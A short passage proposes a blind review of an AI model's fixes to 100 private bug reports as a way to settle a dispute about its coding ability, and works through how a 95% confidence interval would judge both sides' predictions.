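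For the software claim, both sides could agree on a blind review of the model's fixes for 100 recent bug reports from a company's private projects. The model's defender would choose the harness, and the critic would check that the reports were typical. Suppose the defender predicts that reviewers will accept at least 80% of the fixes, and the critic predicts less than 50%. If reviewers accept 65 of the 100, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%, so both predictions were probably wrong.
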